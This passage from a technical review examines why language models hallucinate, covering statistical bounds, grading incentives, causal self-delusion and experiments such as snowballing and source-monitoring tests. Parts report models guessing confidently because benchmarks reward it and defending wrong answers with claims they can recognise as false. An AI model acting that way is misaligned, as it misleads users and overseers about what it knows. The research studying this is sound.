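Training text that contains many examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem either. In the formal model, each question has a fixed probability of getting an answer in the training text and otherwise gets an abstention, and a well-fitted base model copies those frequencies. It declines to give someone's birthday about as often as writers do, but writers decline when they don't know the date. An obituary writer knows the date, and a model that imitates the writer without having learned the date will supply one anyway. The statistical theory is therefore closer to the objectivity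 argument than its deflationary tone suggests, because a base model reproduces writers' confidence whether or not it has learned what they knew.

The singleton bound extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which showed that a calibrated model writing without a prompt hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that occur once in its training data. The paper's example is a post about what a certain Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole posts like this will nearly always produce false ones. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the posts the model writes should be invented. The calibration here applies to facts, not words. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were well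 calibrated word by word and mostly produced gibberish.

The later theorem adds prompts and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 also fit the theory. On a multiple-choice exam, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. This support is limited because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, calibration on an exam is not the same as calibration over the facts in freely written text.

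However, giving up calibration may not be enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study what they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model hallucinates with high probability if it innovates and never hallucinates if it doesn't. One of the earlier bounds weakened as the training data grew, which left some hope that a large enough corpus would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava remove that dependence without adding an assumption, so more data alone will not help a model that keeps innovating.

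Their theorem, like the earlier work, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, any new statement is almost certainly false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It is a reasonable assumption for statements about lunches but wrong for arithmetic. A model that has learned addition can correctly write "4,817 plus 2,365 is 7,182" even if that sentence appears in no training text. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. Since it assumes that nothing distinguishes new facts from new fictions, it cannot show that real models are unable to tell them apart.

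### Errors with other causes

The singleton account does not easily explain invented references. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat the titles of books and articles many times, so few titles should be singletons, but models are notorious for making them up. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

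A poor model can fail even when the data contain a clear pattern. A trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it predicts each word from only the previous two. If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible completions are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and gets it right.

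The Is-It-Valid inequality covers all these errors, because its proof doesn't depend on why a model misclassifies a statement. But someone still has to find out how often the model misclassifies each kind of statement, and the theory predicts this rate from the data only for arbitrary facts.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could undo much of this, since developers can reward a model for abstaining where a good text predictor would guess. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist because developers mostly reward guessing instead. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while an abstention scores 0. Even a day of the year picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential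 benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale and may still rank an abstention below a fair reply that contains factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

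| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt asks both models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the first prompt came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

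The two rows for GPT-5-mini are also evidence about whether a model can tell when it is guessing. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost correct and wrong answers in equal proportion. Judging by its totals in the two runs, it kept about 73% of the correct answers and only 27% of the wrong ones.

This counts against the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) that no reward can teach a model when to abstain. They argue that a model's probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model has the information to answer, so any "I don't know" would be one more pattern learned from the training data. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured body of knowledge and forces it to abstain when a claim fails. It let no false answers through, but this shows only that checking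 works where there is something to check against, which is not in dispute. GPT-5-mini's "I don't know" may well be a learned pattern, but it is useful if it appears mainly where the model would have been wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose that graders subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer that has probability p of being right is then

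p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

and this is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) A guess held at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, and some researchers train models with similar rewards, but usually without telling the model what an error will cost.

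In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

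Without the safeguard, however, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. This overconfidence could have come from years of grading on accuracy or from a limited ability to tell good guesses from bad ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) suspect that models have limited discrimination, meaning that their confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated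 model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% required discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

If those figures are representative, developers with better exams would still have to choose between a model that makes things up and one that withholds much of what it knows. Yona and colleagues would have models hedge, so that users see a warning with a doubtful answer. Penalties can still help, since a model may be making poor use of its existing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as the safeguard's success suggests.

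The incentive argument also does not measure how strong the incentive is. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues grant that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models through developers, who choose data, architectures and training methods partly by benchmark scores. The argument establishes the direction of that pressure, but a developer who cared enough about honesty could ignore it.

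### Breadth against consistency

Other theoretical work concerns whether a model given unlimited examples could eventually stop making errors. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which an opponent picks a target set from a list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. The player must reach a point after which it names only new members of the set. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, recount the surprising result that some algorithm can do this for every countable list, even though for most lists no algorithm can identify the target. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm becomes reliable by naming less and less of the set, and they left open whether a player could be reliable and still cover the whole set.

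Suppose the target is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown floor upwards. A cautious player can name ever larger positive numbers and never be wrong, but it will never name a negative one. A player that wants to cover the whole target has to decide how far down to go. If the lowest example so far is −40, that may be the floor, or there may be no floor. Going lower risks an error, while stopping risks leaving out infinitely many numbers, and no finite number of examples can show whether there is a floor.

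Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most lists of candidates, a generator that covers the whole target must hallucinate. Their proof applies to a large class of generators that includes next-token predictors. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently found a version of this trade-off in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

Examples labelled as outside the set remove the conflict. In the number game, a learner told that −41 is outside the set knows that the set has a floor, and will soon find it by seeing more members. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can do the same for language models. Pretraining text consists mostly of things people wanted to say, with few falsehoods marked as false, so on this theory a model needs to see falsehoods labelled as false before it can reliably avoid them.

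Under these theorems, a generator fails at breadth if it misses one truth and at consistency if it could produce one falsehood, so it could fail and still be right nearly all the time. Later work relaxes both standards. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a version by Kleinberg and Wei in which the output may omit infinitely many members of the target as long as it is dense enough in the target. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows errors to continue forever at a limited rate. Raising that limit makes generation possible for more collections, although for some it remains impossible whatever the limit.

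### Is hallucination inevitable?

The strongest claims that hallucination cannot be eliminated come from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable "ground truth". Using a method called diagonalization, they list the models and define a truth in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about something. The construction is valid, but its "truth" is artificial, designed to disagree with each listed model, and a single wrong answer is enough for a model to count as hallucinating.

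In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki and colleagues accept that hallucination is inevitable but deny that it matters much. Errors must occur on infinitely many inputs, but enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of encountering one arbitrarily small. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that this works only if the questions resemble the training data. Otherwise, a model has to generalise, with no guarantee that it will do so correctly. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model cannot satisfy every desirable property at once when answering a single query.

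Most of these results don't apply to a system that may abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates because it looks up questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" in a database, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because only base models have to match the distribution of text.

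Bastounis and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from a theorem about consistency. A system that always answers, and answers consistently however a question is rephrased, must hallucinate infinitely often on certain problems, including some in basic arithmetic. To be consistent and never wrong, it must in effect compute when to give up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* does not apply the theorem directly to current language models because it does not claim that they reason consistently in the required sense.

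*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the main question for systems that may abstain is coverage, meaning how large a class of inputs a system can answer correctly while guaranteeing that it never hallucinates. The impossibility theorems do not make that class small for the questions people ask. For example, a lookup table of capitals and birthdays is computable, and its coverage depends on how many entries it contains.

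### Texts without speakers

The statistical theory explains much less about source confusion than about errors on facts such as birthdays. Its formalism classifies a text as valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it, and treats a prompt as a single block with no record of which parts came from the user and which from the model.

The singleton bound concerns facts missing from the training data, not facts in the transcript, so it does not apply to the party date that the assistant credited to the user. Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no clear statistical reason why hallucinations that depart from a supplied text must occur, since a system could check its output against the text and filter out the mistakes. The Is-It-Valid inequality still formally covers the case, because a model that is bad at judging who said what will write false attributions, but the theory gives no reason why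 a model should be bad at this.

The theorems also assume that every prompt comes from a fixed distribution and that the training data contain ideal dialogues from that same distribution. Kalai and colleagues call this setup unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. It fails in any long conversation, because the model's own replies make up a growing share of the prompt.

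## Causal theory: what happens when a model takes its own words as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues argued that a model that reads its own earlier replies is prone to self-delusion, the error of treating its own output as evidence about the world. The DeepMind report opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the chatbot answers "cheeseburgers" without knowing. The customer says the menu is tacos and the chatbot agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

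A model could make this error even if it were large, well trained on plenty of data, and able to predict human text perfectly.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings of the expert. The recordings show which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not how the expert knew which one to open.

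Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. The prize is in each box equally often, so P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2. The expert is always right, so P(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the model only watches. Before the expert moves, it can do no better than give each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule for updating on evidence gives

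P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and therefore P(prize | a = 1) = 1. The model is right to be certain, because this expert never makes a mistake.

Now suppose that the model has to choose. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates as it did when watching the expert, its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 1. If it had picked box 2, the same update would have raised the probability of box 2 to 1. Half the time the box it picks contains a frog, an outcome to which it had given probability 0.

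The problem comes from a confounder, a hidden factor that influences two things and so makes one informative about the other. The prize's location influences both which box the expert opens and what is inside that box, but it doesn't influence the model's random pick.

A falling barometer needle is evidence of a coming storm because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, but pushing the needle down with a finger provides no evidence of a storm. Statisticians call updating on an observed reading conditioning and setting the reading by hand intervening. They mark an intervention with the do-operator, so P(storm | do(needle down)) is the probability of a storm after somebody has pushed the needle down, which disconnects it from the air pressure that normally moves it.

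A model that picks at random is equally likely to open box 1 wherever the prize is. Its choice therefore leaves P(θ = 1) at 1/2, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

### The term that an intervention drops

Let o be whatever the model observes after the choice. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

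P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would make this choice if θ were true. The term should be included when the choice was made by someone who knew θ, and dropped when the model made it without that knowledge. The model may still learn from o, the consequences of its action.

To determine whether to include the term, a system needs information about who acted. This is a minimal form of the distinction between self and other, without the concept of a self that Strawson and Davidson discussed. A reliable label on each item identifying who produced it would be enough. Ortega and colleagues compare its role to that of the efference copy in animals. The result also shows precisely how confusing self with other can cause a system to confuse fantasy with fact. If it treats its own guess as an informed person's choice, it will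 treat the guess as a fact.

But how a model should treat its own words also depends on whether they cause what they describe. If somebody filled the boxes after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one, the model would be right to be certain that the prize was there, because its choice would have caused it. Fiction works the same way, since naming Freedonia's capital in a comic sketch makes the name true in the sketch. Writing down a real person's birthday, however, has no effect on when they were born. The do-operator gives the right answer in both cases only if the model knows what causes what.

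The error builds up over a longer game. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. A model imitated the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. When it treated its own pulls as interventions, it had largely settled on the best arm by the end of all three runs they show. When it conditioned on its pulls, it settled on the best arm in one run and a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five.

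Under conditioning, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a failure to pay out multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds, which raises the probability the model assigns to that arm being best. Under intervention, the same loss would cut the odds to a third of their previous value.

### From boxes to authors

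Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a text version in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model has to say who wrote a research paper, doesn't know, and guesses "Maxwell". Its input then includes the statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements have usually seen the paper, so a model that learned from their writing will treat its own guess as evidence and base later text on it.

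Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the model gives Maxwell a 5% chance of being the author, and human writers name Maxwell 95% of the time when Maxwell is the author and 0.1% of the time when somebody else is. If the model reads the name in a human's text, it should raise its probability from 5% to about 98%. If the model wrote the name, the probability should stay at 5%. A model that treats its own text like a human's will go on to describe Maxwell's methods and earlier papers as confidently as if it had looked them up. Training on more human text would not correct this, because the inference is right for human text.

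The theory also suggests why the assistant credited the party date to the user, which the statistical theory did not explain. An assistant in a human-written dialogue who mentions 15 June has usually heard the date from the other person. A model that reads its own placeholder the same way would infer that the user gave the date.

The delusion disappears if the context contains what the expert knows, for example because the user has attached the paper with its title page, since conditioning and intervening then lead to the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible when the context is informative enough, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. In the party example, the model can read all the user's messages, so a competent model should not make the inference unless it has reason to think the user gave the date somewhere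 else.

### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on models that build on their own mistakes, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

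Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone, for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Both models had supported wrong answers with statements they could identify as false. The researchers called this hallucination snowballing.

ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17%. These figures are a poor measure of the models' ability, because every question in a set had the same right answer, and a model that leaned towards the other answer would get nearly all of them wrong. The rejection rates are the important result, because they rule out simple ignorance as the cause of most of the false explanations.

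Self-delusion would explain these results. A person who says that 9,677 is not prime has usually found a factor, so a factor is likely to come next. The model cannot test a large number for primality in the single step that produces its first word, so it outputs "No" before finding a factor and then continues as though it had found one. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, error rates fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still involved snowballing, but from a mistake within the reasoning.

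*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing more simply, as the result of learned associations between pieces of text. A mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, and repeated wrong answers strengthen the link to the wrong continuation. If these associations were the full explanation, it would not matter who had written the words. Zhang and colleagues never presented the same wrong answer as someone else's, so their results fit both accounts.

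### Changing the author and keeping the words

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the missing comparison. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. Then they asked for a final answer, either with the first answer visible in the transcript or with "xx" in its place. Some versions of the second prompt also included made-up advice attributed to another model.

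The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer, even though seeing that answer gave it no information it could not already work out.

The self-delusion theory predicts this, and a control experiment supports its claim about context. The model had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong number. The model changed the answer about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying its earlier words when it could easily check them.

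Another control fits the theory less well. When the prompt said that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect vanished: Gemma switched in 33% of cases with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. Gemma evidently did distinguish its own answer from another model's, but it gave more weight to its own, even though only the other model's answer might contain new information. Ortega and colleagues' model makes a different mistake, which is to treat its own words like everyone else's. Kumaran and colleagues compare Gemma's bias to the human tendency to favour a choice after making it. The bias could also come from training text, in which people who have stated an opinion tend to defend it.

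*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar asymmetry with planted errors. It placed the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, moving the error from the user's message to the model's reply reduced accuracy by an average of 64.5% in relative terms. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its own.

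The test does not completely isolate authorship, because in one condition the model starts a new turn, which invites a reply to what came before, and in the other it continues partway through its own message. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role. The size of the effect also applies only to planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may not have known enough to catch most of the rest.

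Among more recent commercial models, the asymmetry is smaller or depends on the task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with wrong answers that came either from the user or from the model's own apparent earlier turns. On problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 39% with the user's wrong answers and 37% with the model's supposed ones. On coding problems, it fell by 45% with the user's and 36% with the model's. On controversial questions, the model's supposed statements had more influence than the user's. The models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the transcript showed them taking the opposite one, and in 18% when the user took it.

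The near-equal losses mean that much of the harm comes from having a wrong answer in the context at all, as the association account would predict. The models may still have taken account of who was speaking, because a user's suggestion also invites deference. The association account cannot explain why Gemma's bias disappeared when only the attribution changed.

### Larger models and models that reason

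If self-delusion came from poor prediction, larger models should show less of it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt gave each word in a list a number, and at every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured how often the model added correctly at turn 100.

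The more errors its history contained, the worse the model did. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they also got worse as errors increased. Because the prompt contained all the relevant facts, false conclusions about the numbers cannot explain the decline, but a false conclusion about the writer may. Douglas and colleagues point out that an agent's identity can also be a hidden variable. A transcript full of wrong sums is good evidence that its author is careless, so a model that predicts the text accurately will continue it with more errors.

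Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion version, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate after both true and false claims. The chance of a false claim after a true one was 74% in the small model and 29% in the larger one, and multiplying by the two ratios puts the chance after a false one at about 80% and 50%. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable therefore holds only for the relative increase in errors after a false claim.

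Chakrabarti's finding about uncertainty is better evidence. At the start of a false claim, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumped, then fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A model that takes its own guess as information should become confident in this way. But part of the drop may occur only because the rest of a name is easy to predict once the model has written its first syllable.

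Models that reason before answering seem to escape some of these effects. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the Qwen3 models with thinking enabled kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, so they may have succeeded by ignoring their own words rather than judging them correctly. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), such models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on step-by-step tasks, but did worse on the logic test LogiQA2.

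But the reasoning is also text that the model wrote, and an error there can mislead it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added one sentence to a model's reasoning saying that its second-choice action was the correct one. This shifted the model towards that action, mainly because of the sentence's content rather than the added length. The shift was smaller when the model was already confident.

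### Teaching a model which words are its own

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two kinds of error signal. For anything that comes from outside, the model predicts what will happen, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to what did happen. They call this factual teaching. For its own actions, the model predicts what the expert would do and acts on that prediction. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the penalty depends in the same way on the probability the model gave to that action. This is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never takes place.

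In the box game, the model would open a box at random and find a prize half the time and a frog the other half. Factual teaching on those outcomes would lower its predicted probability of a prize from 1 to 1/2. In a longer game, the expert's corrections would teach it that its own earlier choices are not evidence of what the expert knows.

To hold a conversation, the model has to learn two responses to every piece of text, one for when a user wrote it and another for when the model wrote it. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of x and do(x) as different symbols. Role markers in a chat transcript could mark that difference, but only if training teaches the model to use them that way.

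The method needs an expert who knows the hidden variable and can respond to whatever the model does, so finished transcripts are not enough. If the recorded expert wrote "Chen" and the model writes "Maxwell", the transcript doesn't show how the expert would have continued from "Maxwell". Another transcript that begins with "Maxwell" may concern a different paper. More transcripts would not solve this, so the designers would have to make assumptions about what the experts knew and how it affected what they wrote. Ortega and colleagues left open how to build such assumptions into training. Post-training on example answers written by people has the same problem, because the person writing as the assistant may have looked things up.

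Douglas and colleagues found that a model can lose the delusion by training on the results of its own actions, without an expert. They trained a small network on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code never changed, and the other five varied from game to game. The experts knew the code and never had to try again, so the network learned to expect success after its own guesses too. They then trained it on games it had played itself, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the predicted and true chances of success, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock about as often as before, 17% of the time compared with 16%, since the training didn't reveal the part of the code that varied.

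Reinforcement learning in post-training has the same general form, because the model generates answers and is then scored on them. It may therefore teach a model to discount its own guesses. Post-trained models do have some ability to distinguish their own words from others', since in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model by default disowned words that the researchers had inserted into its response. However, Douglas and colleagues did not test the idea on full-scale language models, and scoring the final answer rewards a model for discounting a guess only when relying on that guess would have lowered the score.

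Some narrower training has worked. Tsui reduced the blind spot of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 76% with 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included corrections. But adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across models, which suggests that the models could already correct themselves but lacked a prompt to do so. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations with planted mistakes, which made them much better at resisting such mistakes. The gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts at a problem, where the mistakes are the model's own.

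A cruder option is to remove or shorten the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared full transcripts of real conversations with shortened ones. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave equally good answers with about an eighth of the text. Shortening the transcripts also kept some errors from spreading between turns. In the party conversation, cutting the old drafts would remove the invented date, 15 June, but also any suggestion of the assistant's that the user had since accepted.

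## Experiments on whether models can tell their own text from other text

A model can avoid self-delusion only if it uses role markers or other clues to tell which words are its own. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether models can do this. Some asked models directly who supplied a word or wrote a message, while others measured how models react to their own text without asking about it. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments use different definitions of a model's own text: a word the model thought up, anything under the assistant's role marker, or text the model itself generated.

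### Words supplied and words made up

Ranjan and colleagues gave six open models a version of the word-pair task that psychologists use to study reality monitoring. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two were Llama models from Meta. In half of the trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received one word and a blank, and had to generate the second word. It then had to label the second word "external" if the task had provided it or "internal" if the model had generated it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

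When asked immediately, every model identified all its own words. This was easy because the prompt with the blank was only a few lines back in the transcript. The models had more trouble with supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B judged 94% of them correctly when it did the whole task in one reply, and all of them when the steps were spread over four turns. Gemma 3 12B judged only 48% correctly over four turns.

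Some errors began when a model miscopied a word. In the one-reply version, Gemma 3 12B replaced the supplied word in 63% of trials, an error that Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. If the model then called the word its own, it was right in a sense, since nobody had supplied the word it wrote. But copying errors do not explain the 48%. Over four turns, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10% of the words, and it still judged the source of the correctly copied ones barely better than chance.

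In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. The models' advantage in identifying their own words then reversed. Without feedback, the six models correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones on average.

Most of the models could hardly tell supplied words from their own and tended to answer "external". They gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own, so they were right about 57% of the time overall, when guessing would give 50%. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Ranjan and colleagues see a parallel between the results and Johnson and Raye's theory, in which perceived events leave richer traces than imagined ones, but the tendency to answer "external" is a simpler explanation for most of the models.

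A measure called d′ separates real discrimination from a preference for one answer:

d′ = z(share of own words called internal) − z(share of supplied words called internal)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that cannot tell the words apart scores 0, whichever answer it prefers. For a model that favors neither answer, a score of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct on both kinds of word. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

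The models' bias toward answering "external" is more dangerous than the opposite bias, because a model that calls its own word external makes the same mistake as the assistant in the party example. People given the same word lists share this bias, although they distinguish the sources well above chance.

A model could fail even though the earlier exchanges were part of the same conversation. It had written the second word in its reply in both kinds of trial, copying it in one and inventing it in the other, so the assistant's role marker did not show who had come up with the word. The model had to find the right exchange and check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank.

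Feedback after each answer brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, which removed the preference but did not change overall accuracy. The effect differed greatly between models. After 10 pairs with feedback, Llama 3.3 70B improved a little, while Gemma 3 12B began to give the wrong source more often than the right one. Feedback also raised the odds of a reading hallucination nearly fourfold.

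In the immediate test, the models were more confident when they were right. After the delay, their confidence no longer helped identify the right answers, as average confidence in right and wrong answers from the same run differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. With feedback after 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, below the chance level of 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between its confidence about its own words and its confidence about supplied ones.

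### The mark of the model's own role

When a model gives a wrong answer about the source of a word, its network may hold no information about the source, or it may hold that information but not use it in the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, examined the internal states of 25 open models from 14 developers. They took 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in a conversation three times, as an assistant, user and system message. The words were identical, so any difference in the network's internal state had to come from the role.

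A network processes text in successive layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two states. If D_US is the distance between the user and system versions of a message, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them, then

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

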